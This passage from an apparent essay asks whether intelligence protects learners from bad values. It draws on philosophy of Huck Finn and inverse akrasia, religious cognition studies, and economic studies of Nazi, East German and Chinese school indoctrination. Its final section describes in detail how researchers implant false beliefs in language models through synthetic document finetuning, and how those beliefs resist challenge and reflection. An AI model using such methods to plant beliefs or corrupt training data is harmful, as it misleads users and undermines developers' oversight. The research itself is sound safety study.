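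Bennett's second case is Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS and ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler told a group of SS generals that they had stood among heaps of corpses and, apart from a few weaklings, had remained "decent fellows". He wanted his men to become neither heartless nor so soft that they broke down. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to a divided mind. Bennett concludes that Himmler had real sympathies and sincere principles, and that he acted on the principles. Himmler's account of himself deserves some suspicion, because a mass murderer has reason to describe his work as a painful duty. But if Bennett is right, sympathy can survive a bad morality without stopping a person from acting on it.

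Bennett's other case is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century New England theologian and a first-rate philosopher. Edwards argued that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad, so eternal torment is exactly the right punishment. He added that the saved will rejoice as they watch the damned suffer. Bennett suspects that ordinary sympathy played only a small part in Edwards's life. Edwards was about as intelligent as people get, but this doesn't seem to have made him pity the damned. He tormented nobody himself, but it is easy to hold a terrible belief and still behave decently when the belief doesn't require you to do anything terrible, and his doctrine left the punishment to God.

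After fooling the slave hunters, Huck gives up on morality and decides to do whatever "come handiest at the time". Bennett expects good results because Huck is kind, but he doesn't recommend this to others, because people need principles to guide them when anger or depression weakens their sympathies. He would rather people kept their principles and checked them against their sympathies. He thinks the poet Wilfred Owen did something like this in the First World War, which turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. But people shouldn't always follow their sympathies. For example, a mother may be wrong to keep the doctor away because she can't bear her sick child's screams.

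Owen is a real example of a learner who gave up a value his society had taught him. To change his mind, he had to see men die and be able to feel horror at it.

### What Huck noticed

Philosophers use the word *akrasia* for acting against one's own best judgement, usually by doing something worse. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, discusses *inverse akrasia*, in which the person's judgement is bad but the act is right. She asks whether Huck deserves any credit. He would deserve none if he spared Jim by some blind reflex, like the one that makes people fond of animals with big eyes. In the reading she prefers, Huck keeps taking in evidence on the raft that Jim is a person like himself, with the same language, the same superstitions and much the same ignorance. He never draws the conclusion, but to his own surprise he apologises to Jim, which was unthinkable in a society that treated black men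 as less than human. By the time he has the chance to betray Jim, he has come to see him as a person without realising it.

Arpaly's reading supports the resistance claim better than Bennett's does, because she attributes Huck's behaviour partly to learning. Huck has perceived things that his beliefs don't yet reflect. According to Metapsychology's review of her later book, *Unprincipled Virtue*, she thinks it can even be rational to act against one's best judgement when that judgement rests on ignorance or bias. A general learner taught that some group of people doesn't matter might likewise collect evidence against the false claims behind the lesson.

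But evidence about people influences only a learner that cares about people. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, recorded surprisingly frequent attacks of compassion for the regime's victims. He called them weakness of will and blamed them on fatigue and stress. Arpaly imagines him giving in one evening and letting a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. She says he would deserve little credit, even if he acted for the same reasons as Huck, because he normally got over such feelings easily. She measures the depth of a concern partly by how much it takes to stop someone acting on it. Huck's whole upbringing couldn't stop him, whereas Goebbels would have had to be tired to act on his compassion.

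Other philosophers disagree about Huck. *Huck Finn the Inverse Akratic* (2008) traces his conduct to strong empathy, connected to a principle of justice. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) questions whether inverse akrasia is the right description and proposes moral incapacity instead. Huck is a fictional character, so no further evidence will settle this. Arpaly says plenty of real people are like him, such as the student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, preaches selfishness and then loses sleep helping his classmates.

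Her account also suggests that good people are harder to corrupt if they care about what is in fact morally relevant than if they care about doing whatever they take to be moral. Suppose a brilliant teacher persuades two women that morality requires them to inform on their neighbours. The first wants above all to do the right thing, whatever that is, so she starts informing. The second cares about her neighbours, so she refuses, even though she now believes that refusing is wrong. However, the first woman would have been easier to improve by argument if she had started with bad principles.

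The same trade-off applies to value learning, because someone who controls the evidence about what people want can corrupt the machine's goal.

### The idea people profess and the idea they use

Huck's belief about slavery was sincere, but in other cases a belief fails to guide people because they profess one idea and think with another. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996), the psychologists Barrett and Keil looked for such a gap in how university students think about God. They asked students of many religions, and some of none, to assume that God exists and describe God. Nearly all agreed that God knows everything and can do many mental tasks at once, and nobody said that God is in only one place at a time.

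The students also listened to eight short stories and were asked whether certain information had been in them. In one, a boy whose leg is trapped between two rocks in a river prays. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but soon responds by pushing one of the rocks. One test item was the statement that God "had just finished answering another prayer" when he helped the boy. That isn't in the story, and a God who can do everything at once wouldn't need to finish one prayer before starting the next.

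The students answered 86.2% of the items on ordinary facts correctly but only 38.8% of the items on God, which is worse than guessing. They "remembered" a God who moves about and takes prayers in turn. Another group still made many such errors with the printed stories in front of them, so bad memory doesn't explain the result. When Barrett and Keil asked 13 students to retell four of the stories in their own words, 12 added human limitations unprompted. Some wrote that a jet was so loud God couldn't hear two birds singing.

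Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, blames the stories' wording. The river story says that "though" God was answering another prayer, he responded before long. That "though" makes sense only if being busy elsewhere is an obstacle, so a competent reader will picture a God who can be busy. Barrett and Keil had tried to rule this out by replacing God with three invented beings who had the relevant divine powers. Measured against their score on the ordinary items, readers were 92.5% accurate about these beings, compared with 62.2% for God, so the wording doesn't force anyone to make the error. Westh replies that these readers had a written description of the beings' powers to refer to. He seems to be right that the stories push readers towards a human-like God. The gap between the questionnaire and the stories remains, but it may mean only that people use whichever idea of God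 suits the task.

Later work found a smaller gap without using stories. In *Representational coexistence in the God concept*, Barlev, Mermelstein and German tested Christians aged 18 to 87 on statements about God. Some statements, such as "God can hear what I say to myself", fit Christian doctrine but clash with the way people think about other people. The Psychonomic Society's *God is human-like* reports that participants were slower and 7% less accurate when intuition and doctrine disagreed. The difference didn't shrink with age. Three participants with master's degrees in theology who had taught religion also slowed down.

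These experiments suggest that later teaching can add a new idea without replacing the earlier one, though none of them measured conduct. One language model similarly used a false law of gravity in one task and rejected it in another. A machine that learned decent values first might therefore keep them after being taught bad ones, but a machine that learned bad values first might keep those too, since decades of sermons apparently didn't remove the first idea.

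### Beliefs that cost nothing

Van Leeuwen (2014) argues in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* that some of what people call belief is a different attitude. A factual belief, such as the belief that the stove is hot, applies in every practical setting, and people give it up when evidence contradicts it. It also provides the background for other attitudes, so someone who only imagines that the stove is cold still keeps their hand off it. Van Leeuwen thinks that religious "credence" tends to lack all of these properties. It carries a sense of how one ought to live, people elaborate it freely, and it responds to special authorities. A review of his later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of Jews who say at a Passover meal that God spared their firstborn sons, but at other times readily accept that the story is historically false.

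Levy, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, objects that many beliefs about ordinary matters also come and go with the context, and that religious beliefs often do guide behaviour. Bennett's essay gives the example of churchmen who had heretics tortured to change their theological opinions. A later commentary, *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*, argues that when religious people don't act as believers should, the content of the belief often explains why, without any need for a special attitude. Van Leeuwen, in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, rejects Levy's account. Whoever is right, some professed beliefs guide behaviour and others don't. Anyone relying on a bad belief not to guide behaviour would have to know in advance which kind it was. The creed alone may not show this, since the torturers professed much the same one as their gentler neighbours.

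The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a more general explanation in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are much less gullible than commonly thought. They compare what others tell them with what they already think, and they consider the speaker's competence and motives. They are hard to persuade when being wrong would seriously harm them. False beliefs spread most easily when holding them has few practical consequences.

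Mercier's best-known example is "Pizzagate", a rumour from the 2016 American election campaign that senior Democrats were abusing children at a pizzeria in Washington. Many people professed to believe it. Edgar Maddison Welch took a rifle to the restaurant to free the children, fired it, found no children and surrendered. Other believers left one-star reviews. Mercier points out that a bad review is a very odd response if you think a restaurant is holding children captive. Welch's behaviour, though criminal, made much more sense given the belief.

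Mercier's explanation is plausible, but "almost nobody acted on it" needs some qualification, because the staff also received threats, which take little effort but can still do harm. The case is also less reassuring about machines than about people. If a language model held a hundred million conversations a day and acted on a bad belief in only one in a million, it would still act on that belief about a hundred times a day.

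The reason people are cautious doesn't carry over easily to models either. A person who believes the wrong stranger may lose money or get hurt, but a model in training loses nothing by accepting a false lesson, and the training program rewards it for doing so. Caution doesn't always protect people, since studies of schools have found that some indoctrination worked.

### What holds people back

In the analogy, decent conduct comes with general intelligence. But several other things restrain people with bad beliefs. Sympathy is the obvious one, and Huck's story isolates it fairly well, because the law requires him to turn Jim in and everyone he knows would want him to.

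People can act better than their beliefs out of self-interest, without being kind or particularly bright. Arpaly discusses Immanuel Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a good reputation is profitable. His customers get fair prices as long as honesty is profitable. Similarly, a bigot may serve customers he despises to keep his job, and someone who thinks violence is noble may avoid it to stay out of prison.

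Social pressure can keep people acting better than their beliefs for years and then reverse. Arpaly imagines a long-time friend who has never wronged you, and who cheerfully informs on you once the Nazis come to power. The friend may be no less intelligent than before, but the circumstances that made decency easy have gone, and the friendship depended on nothing else. Himmler's subordinates worked in an organisation that praised killing as hard and honourable work. Someone who had met many of these people ten years earlier might have concluded that ordinary people are safe whatever they believe.

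Laziness and fatigue also stop many people from acting on terrible principles, because doing so usually takes effort. A machine that pursues its goals all day without getting tired would lack this protection.

The loose link between belief and conduct also lets people with good beliefs behave badly. Arpaly mentions the liberal who recoils from people of another race and the Christian who beats his children. She also describes Mary, who has promised to return a friend's book and knows that keeping it will cause distress, but doesn't go to the post office because it is freezing outside. Arpaly thinks such people are as common as those who act better than their convictions, though she offers no count. If she is right, the loose link doesn't favour decency overall, and anyone reassured that a machine might not act on bad principles has equal reason to worry that it might not act on good ones.

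The protection is also weaker when the victim is far away. Huck was with Jim and could hear him. Arpaly says that some choices, such as voting, are hard to get right without the ability to think well about moral questions, however decent one's instincts. She regards some of Hitler's voters as morally average people who reasoned poorly and so were easily won over by a candidate promising jobs and order. They never had to face a victim in the polling booth. Much of what a machine does, such as drafting a policy or sorting applications, is closer to voting than to Huck's situation, because the people affected are not present.

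### What a machine would need

Part of the analogy holds. A harmful belief, even a sincere one, doesn't always lead to harmful conduct, because other motives can get in the way. A general learner taught that cruelty is right may argue for cruelty but be unable to go through with it.

This could protect people only if the machine had a concern for them that didn't depend on its stated principles, since the bad lesson changes those. The concern would have to be strong enough to guide what the machine does even when all its arguments favor acting otherwise, and it would have to extend to people the machine knows only as entries in a file. Intelligence could help, but only by giving a machine that already had this concern evidence that those people matter in all the ways the lesson denied.

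Language models may pick up something that works like this concern from human writing, which would fit Heylighen's account of how they absorb values. It is unclear whether it would survive if someone trained the model to behave badly. Huck's teachers taught him principles, but they never watched him on the raft and corrected his hesitation until it stopped. A training program can do that because it works on conduct as well as principles. External restraints, such as people who check the model's work and can shut it down, might still hold, but that would not depend on how the model got its values.

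## School indoctrination and how long it lasted

Governments have used schools to teach children contempt for other people, and economists have measured how much of that contempt remained half a century later. Because no ethics committee would approve an experiment that taught children contempt, economists look for *natural experiments*, in which history or policy exposed some people to a lesson but not others who were otherwise much like them.

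### Children of the Nazi schools

After 1933 the Nazi government rebuilt the whole German curriculum around race. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its training handbook covered racial ideology. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), the economists Voigtländer and Voth looked for lasting effects of this teaching in a national survey, conducted in 1996 and 2006, that included seven questions about Jews. The sample included about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents.

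Voigtländer and Voth classed people as committed antisemites if they answered three questions with a 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, where 7 was the most hostile: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for money. About 4% of the sample met this definition. Among people born in the 1930s the share was about 10%, more than double the share among those born in the decade before or after. After adjusting for education, sex and several other differences, Voigtländer and Voth put the gap between people born in the 1930s and everyone else at 5.8 percentage points. The share among everyone else was 3.6%.

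Old age alone doesn't explain the prejudice of people born in the 1930s, because on this measure they were much more hostile than the even older people born in the 1920s. But some of the gap did come from comparing old people with young ones, since it shrank to 3.9 points when Voigtländer and Voth left out everyone born after 1949.

The low figure for people born in the 1920s is also a problem for the theory, because they went to Nazi schools too. Voigtländer and Voth found that this group's *average* answers were more hostile than other people's, and that its women were more likely to be committed antisemites. Only the male extremists were missing. Voigtländer and Voth think many of them died in the war, because young fanatics often volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the combat branch of the SS, which had very high casualties. They support this by showing that fewer men of that age survived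 to enter the sample in places with more antisemitic activity. The explanation is reasonable, but they needed it only because the simple prediction failed.

It is also hard to tell how much of the effect came from schools. The youngest people in the 1930s group were six when the war ended and had barely started lessons. Voigtländer and Voth found that the effect was no larger in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members per head, and they conclude that schools and youth organisations probably caused most of it. But every town had Nazi schools, so they couldn't compare towns with and without them. These children also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation at an impressionable age, and the study can't separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of the lessons.

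### Where the lesson found a welcome

The towns already differed in how antisemitic people were before the Nazis arrived. Between 1890 and 1912, parties with a purely anti-Jewish programme stood in German national elections and won more than 40% of the vote in some districts. A century later, nearly 8% of respondents were committed antisemites in the third of places where these parties had done best, and just over 2% in the third where they had done worst.

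Nazi teaching widened this difference. The estimates imply that in a town where the old parties had won no votes, growing up in the 1930s added 4.3 percentage points to the chance of being a committed antisemite. In a town where they had won 10%, it added

4.3 + 0.399 × 10 ≈ 8.3 points.

The teaching worked about twice as well in places where a tenth of voters had already agreed with it as in places where none had. It still worked in the second group, although Voigtländer and Voth counted towns without an antisemitic candidate as having no antisemitic votes. The survey also recorded where people lived when they were interviewed, and many of them had gone to school elsewhere.

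In an interview that Sokol (2015) reported in the *Jerusalem Post*, Voth said indoctrination can work and can last surprisingly long, but has to be compatible with something people already believe. That requirement is slightly stronger than his own estimates support, since they show a smaller but not negligible effect in towns without a record of antisemitic voting.

The result fits the view that people check what others tell them against what they already think. But it counts against the claim that a general intelligence would be hard to teach wrong values, because people end up checking lessons against local opinion, which can be vile. Alfons Heck, who rose high in the Hitler Youth as a boy, later wrote that children born into Nazism had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and that few were.

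Still, about nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites when surveyed. Perhaps they never accepted what they were taught, or accepted it and later changed their minds, or still believed it but had learned not to admit it to an interviewer. No one asked them the same questions in 1945, so the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The Forward's *Germans Who Grew Up in Nazi Era More Anti-Semitic* quotes Voth as saying, "The striking thing is that it doesn't go away afterward," but he and Voigtländer showed only that some of it persists.

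Some of the indoctrination's effect may also have reached people who never went to school under the Nazis. Towns with an especially high share of committed antisemites among people born in the 1930s also had a higher share among people born after 1945, and even after 1975. This was true after allowing for how the town had voted before the First World War. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, an earlier working paper by Voigtländer and Voth (2012), reports evidence that parents passed such attitudes to their children.

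### What East Germans expected from the state

Researchers have to question the same people more than once to see whether their values fade. The German Socio-Economic Panel does this, and it has covered both halves of the country since 1990. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used it in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* to study the effects of 45 years of communism. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. The answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces".

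East Germany is a useful case because its regime promoted the view that the state should look after the sick, and then disappeared almost overnight. The Allies' bargaining and the position of their armies determined the border, so it didn't divide Germans who liked a large state from Germans who didn't. Income per head had also been nearly the same on both sides before the war. The view itself isn't harmful, and many people who never lived under communism share it.

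In 1997, people who had lived in the East before reunification were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say these things should be mainly the state's job, depending on the question. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln adjusted these figures for income, occupation, education and family size. To separate the regime's effect from that of age, they compared how opinions varied with age on each side. Older West Germans tended to want less from the state than younger ones, while older East Germans tended to want more. The gap between East and West was 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. Aging alone can't explain why the two patterns run in opposite directions, but years spent under the regime can.

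Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln acknowledge that the regime taught in many ways besides school, and that state television, a controlled press and simple habit may all have mattered. About a quarter of the gap between East and West arose because the East was poorer after reunification and gained from redistribution between regions. Migration may also have contributed. Around three million people moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and if they disliked the state more than those who stayed, the East would look more statist even if the regime had changed nobody's views. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln answer that differences due only to migration should have stayed constant in each person, whereas people's opinions did change. Migration therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could still account for some of the gap that remained.

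Another of their results helps separate beliefs from values. East Germans were 11 points more likely than West Germans to agree that social conditions determine a person's possibilities in life, a basic tenet of communist ideology. Anyone who believes that society causes poverty has a reason to want society to pay for it. Yet when Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared people who gave the same answer, the East-West gap in what they wanted from the state was only slightly smaller. One vague survey question can't capture a world view, but the result suggests that correcting the belief would have left most of the preference in place.

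People could keep the preference without liking the regime. In 2018 interviews, some East Germans said they had joined the protests and opposition movements of 1989 and 1990. Excluding former party members and people who had held sensitive state jobs, this group had given more statist answers than West Germans to four of the five questions in 1997. They may have thought about it and decided, quite reasonably, that social security was one thing the regime got right.

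### Minds that change and generations that pass

A value can become rarer in a country in two ways: people who hold it can give it up, or they can die and younger people who never held it can take their place. Suppose that half of the people who went to the old schools hold some view and only a fifth of those who went to the new schools do. If 60% of adults went to the old schools, the share who hold the view is

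0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%.

Twenty years later, only 30% of adults went to the old schools, and the share has fallen to

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20% = 29%.

It looks as though the country is changing its mind, but nobody has.

Between 1997 and 2002, the gap between East and West shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln repeated the calculation using only people who had answered in both years, and most of the narrowing remained. They concluded that about two thirds of it came from people changing their opinions and one third from younger generations replacing older ones. If both continued at the same rate, the views of East and West would meet one to two generations (20 to 40 years) after reunification.

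That straight-line projection was based on only two points in time, and the trend didn't continue. When interviewers asked the same five questions again in 2017, the gap remained on all of them and had narrowed significantly since 2002 only on the question about the unemployed. At the pace of those fifteen years, opinions on that question would meet by 2025, but opinions on support for the sick would take another 98 years after 2017, and opinions on people who need care another 208. The larger numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts, since they come from dividing a large gap by a tiny and uncertain change, but they do show how far the process had slowed.

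Most of the remaining movement came from the passing of generations. On the question about the unemployed, the gap fell by 6.8 points between 2002 and 2017 in the sample as a whole. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, it fell by 0.5 points. They had apparently changed their minds as much as they were going to within about twelve years of reunification, and then more or less stopped. (They may have changed a good deal before 1997 as well, when nobody had yet asked these questions.)

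Some attitudes from the East persisted even among people who never lived under communism. The panel includes more than 800 such people, born between 1990 and 1999. Those with at least one parent from the East were more likely than others to want the state to support families and the old, but the difference was not clear on the other three questions. Whether these young people were born in the East or the West made no significant difference. Their parents' answers predicted theirs well.

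This is mixed evidence for the claim that wrongly taught values would be short-lived. The values people were taught partly wore off after the teaching stopped, but mostly in the early years. Extrapolating from the first few years would have greatly overestimated how much those values would fade.

### New textbooks in China

In both German cases, the effects of schooling are mixed with the other effects of dictatorship. China offered a cleaner test when it introduced new high-school textbooks between 2004 and 2010. The education ministry wanted pupils to form "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". Provinces switched in different years, and only pupils entering high school used the new books, so pupils one year apart in the same province could study different politics textbooks for three years.

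In the spring of 2013, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017, *Curriculum and ideology*) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, one of China's most selective universities. The students came from 29 provinces and had started high school between 2006 and 2009. Thirteen of those provinces switched to the new curriculum during those years.

The method is called *difference in differences*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pupils with the new book trust officials 0.3 points more than those a year ahead of them with the old one. Younger students might trust officials more anyway. So one looks at the same two year-groups in provinces where the book didn't change, and if the younger group there is more trusting by 0.1 points, the estimated effect of the book is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Cantoni and colleagues did this for all provinces and years at once, with the equation

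*y* = γ + δ + β × *New* + ε.

Here *y* is a student's answer, γ is what the student's year-group has in common, δ is what the province has in common, and ε is everything specific to the student. *New* is 1 for students who had the new book and 0 for the rest, so β is the book's effect. The timing of the switch was not random, because provinces switched when their teachers and materials were ready. But δ captures lasting differences between provinces, so those differences can't distort β.

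Several attitudes moved in the direction the government wanted. Students who had studied the new books trusted officials more, thought them more public-spirited and considered bribery less common and less effective. The share who rated their trust in local government at 4 out of 5 was nearly 12 percentage points higher among these students, before any adjustment for province or year-group. They also thought China more democratic and were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets.

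Other attitudes did not change as the government intended. It wanted a stronger national identity that included ethnic minorities, but any change was too small to distinguish from chance. It also wanted more concern for the environment, but attitudes moved in the opposite direction. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, another high priority. If so, this lesson failed because it conflicted with something the students already cared about.

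The textbooks succeeded largely in changing students' views of how China works, such as how common bribery is and whether officials deserve trust. They failed on identity and the environment, which are closer to what a person cares about. But students' scepticism about democracy also changed, and that is partly a value, so the results don't show that textbooks teach beliefs more easily than values.

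Students' behavior changed less than their opinions. Students with the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks and bonds, which fits their doubts about markets. They were not significantly more politically active, though students in Beijing had few chances to vote. They worked with members of ethnic minorities about as often as before.

Some evidence suggests that the students weren't just giving safe answers. Cantoni and colleagues asked for opinions in a form that didn't resemble an exam, and the answers covered the whole scale. About 65% of students gave their local government 3 out of 5 or less. The effect was also not significantly different among more cautious students. A bigger weakness is that only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates replied, and they may not resemble Chinese teenagers in general. The oldest had also left school only about four years earlier, so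 the survey can't show whether the effect lasted.

The unusual sample makes this a useful test of the resistance claim. These students were extremely good at learning, they knew that the Communist Party shaped the curriculum, and they could find other opinions online. If general intelligence were enough to protect people from slanted teaching, it should have protected them. But without less able students for comparison, we can't tell whether intelligence gave them partial protection. It might even have made them easier to teach, because the college entrance exam tested the new material and they had learned it best.

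### From pupils to machines

There are reasons to expect that machines would fare either worse or better than the people in these studies, in whom bad values took hold and lasted for decades.

Parents, friends and what pupils see for themselves can all contradict a teacher, whereas a model in training sees only the examples its trainers have chosen. But trainers usually give a model deliberate lessons after pretraining, when it has already absorbed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In this respect the model is more like an adult whom someone is trying to convert than a six-year-old in a Nazi school in 1939. Corrupting the pretraining text would be a closer parallel to Nazi schooling.

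The German finding about local attitudes is also hard to apply to a model. Teaching may work best when it fits what the learner already thinks, but a model's training text is so varied that almost any lesson will fit something in it.

How long values last is just as uncertain. The East Germans who changed their minds did so while living in a new country, with new laws, employers and newspapers. A model could answer questions for years without losing anything it had been taught. But its developers can retrain it, and experiments on bad habits in models have begun to measure the results. They can also go back to a copy they saved before the bad lesson, which no one could do for the children of the 1930s.

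Developers also replace their models every year or so, which could remove bad values far faster than one human generation replaces another. But they often train new models partly on text that older ones wrote, and a new model could pick up the older models' values from that text, much as children born after German reunification picked up their parents' views of the state.

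## False facts implanted in language models

Researchers can teach a language model a single false claim, question it as often as they like, and repeat the lesson on a larger model or with different wording. This makes models much easier to study than human pupils. However, most of the experiments have taught facts, and only a few have taught anything like a value.

### Forty thousand documents about a false world

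*Synthetic document finetuning* means fine-tuning a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Believe It or Not* to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion weights. In the main experiments, they taught each copy of the model only one claim.

The researchers started from several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true. The description needs detail because a false fact has consequences. For instance, if gravity faded faster with distance, the year might have a different length, and the description should specify whether it does. A language model then proposed types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, wrote examples of each, and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost roughly $80 per claim.

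Models trained on these documents alone tended to bring up the subject where it didn't belong. To prevent this, Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and put the same tag at the start of every synthetic document. Otherwise the training worked like pretraining. The model learned to mention the claim unprompted mainly after the tag, but it still answered questions as if the claim were true.

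The researchers compared this with two simpler methods. The first stated the claim in the model's written instructions, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. The second edited the weights directly so that the model linked a subject to a new object, as in "the capital of France is Rome". Direct editing failed to implant coherent beliefs, but the written instructions did well enough on some tests to show that a single test of belief isn't sufficient.

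### How deep a belief goes

Slocum and colleagues use *belief depth* to mean how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. They measured it in three ways.

The researchers checked whether the model *used* the claim in related tasks. One model had learned that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in a commercial kitchen and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

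They also challenged the claim in three ways. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that asserted the claim. They had a second model argue against the claim for four turns of conversation.

Finally, they looked at how the model represented the claim *internally*. When a model reads a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*. A probe is a simple formula that tries to tell from this list whether the statement is true:

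*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

Here *p* is the probability the probe assigns to a statement being true, and the researchers fit *w* and *b* using statements they already know to be true or false. If the probe classifies an implanted falsehood as true, the model represents it more like the truths it has learned than like falsehoods.

They also built a stricter probe to test whether any consistent mark separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 true claims and 20 false ones in a smaller model, added 20 subjects they hadn't taught it, and fitted the probe to 59 of these 60 subjects to see whether it could classify the remaining one.

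The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with:

| Type of claim | Example | Use in related tasks | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | High, but also high in the unaltered model | Held | Missed every one |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | High | Held | Missed three of five |
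| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | High | Mostly held | Caught them |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Lower | Often collapsed | Caught them |

The first row is weak evidence, because the unaltered model had no information about those events and often rated the false version likely anyway. The other rows are stronger evidence. Even for an egregious claim, about 80% of the model's open-ended answers fitted the claim in one case. That share fell to 50% when the researchers trained the model for just as long on only 2,000 distinct documents.

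A model may still believe a claim that the stricter probe flags. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe detected traces of this.

### Argument, reflection and evidence

In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues taught one copy of Llama that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The model repeated the false result even when told that it had been fine-tuned on something false. When its opponent argued that a win that narrow could hardly have had such immediate legal effects, the model replied that high turnout in conservative rural counties had offset the suburban vote.

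A copy that had only read the claim in its instructions gave the correct result as soon as the researchers told it to answer from what it really believed. It had used such claims in related tasks about as readily as the fine-tuned model did, so the two would have looked alike from their behavior alone. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a compromise in which researchers train a model to believe whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt. This works better than ordinary instructions, but in a long argument the model gives up these beliefs more easily than those from synthetic document finetuning.

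More time to think made almost no difference to whether a model believed the false facts implanted in it. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and asked it to examine its own knowledge critically. They varied the number of reasoning steps from none to 30, and the time it was told to imagine spending from five seconds to a working day. In one case it noted that 350°F was the common advice for baking cakes but still settled on the implanted figure of 450°F. It switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did switch, it usually moved to the truth if the implanted claim was egregious, but away from the truth if the claim was more plausible.

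This weakens the hope that a learner will drop a false lesson on reflection. Slocum and colleagues suggest that nobody has trained these models to question what they firmly believe, and that later models might learn to. But among models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, the larger ones believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones. The GPT-4.1 series, the most capable models tested, took up false claims especially well. The researchers suspect that larger models learn more from the same amount of text.

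The source of a claim also had little effect on whether the models believed it. Replacing well-known people and institutions in the documents with invented ones made no difference. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, although the same models could recognise that the documents were untrustworthy when asked. Mercier claims that people weigh a speaker's competence and motives, but the models showed no obvious equivalent.

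One kind of warning did work. When the researchers trained a model on conversations in which they told it to *pretend* the claim was true, it apparently learned to play a part, and it went back to the truth once they removed the instructions.

Like the learner with the coin, Llama did respond to evidence, as opposed to argument. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true facts, its belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. But a search that returned the *false* account moved the unaltered model by about as much, even though that model had started with the correct belief. So the correction seems to have come from a general tendency to trust search results, whether true or false. The correction also doesn't change the model's weights, so the false belief is still there when the next conversation begins.

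### Two laws of gravity

The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. The false law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false.

A little arithmetic shows how much that law conflicts with. Suppose gravity weakens as 1/*r*ⁿ, where *r* is the distance from the sun. For a planet in a circular orbit, the time it takes to go round is then proportional to *r* to the power (*n* + 1)/2. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, so its year should last

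- 5.2^1.5 ≈ 11.9 Earth years if *n* = 2 (the true law);
- 5.2² ≈ 27 Earth years if *n* = 3 (the false one).

Jupiter takes 11.9 years to orbit the Sun, and that figure almost certainly appears many times in the model's pretraining text. The same is true of the orbital periods of the other planets, the moon and every satellite. Dustin Johnson's choice of golf league has hardly any consequences outside golf.

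The model had enough information to reject the false law, and it did so when asked to find errors. A plausible explanation is that a physics problem resembles the synthetic documents, while a request to find errors draws more on what the model learned elsewhere. Nothing in ordinary use makes a model compare its answers in the two settings, so the true and false laws can both remain in its weights indefinitely, much as Barrett and Keil's students kept two ideas of God.

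The students, however, used their older idea to follow a story, whereas the model relied on the new lesson in its work and on older knowledge when criticising. So we can't tell which of two conflicting ideas will guide behaviour just from which was learned first. An examiner who only asked the model to criticise the false law would have wrongly concluded that the lesson had failed.

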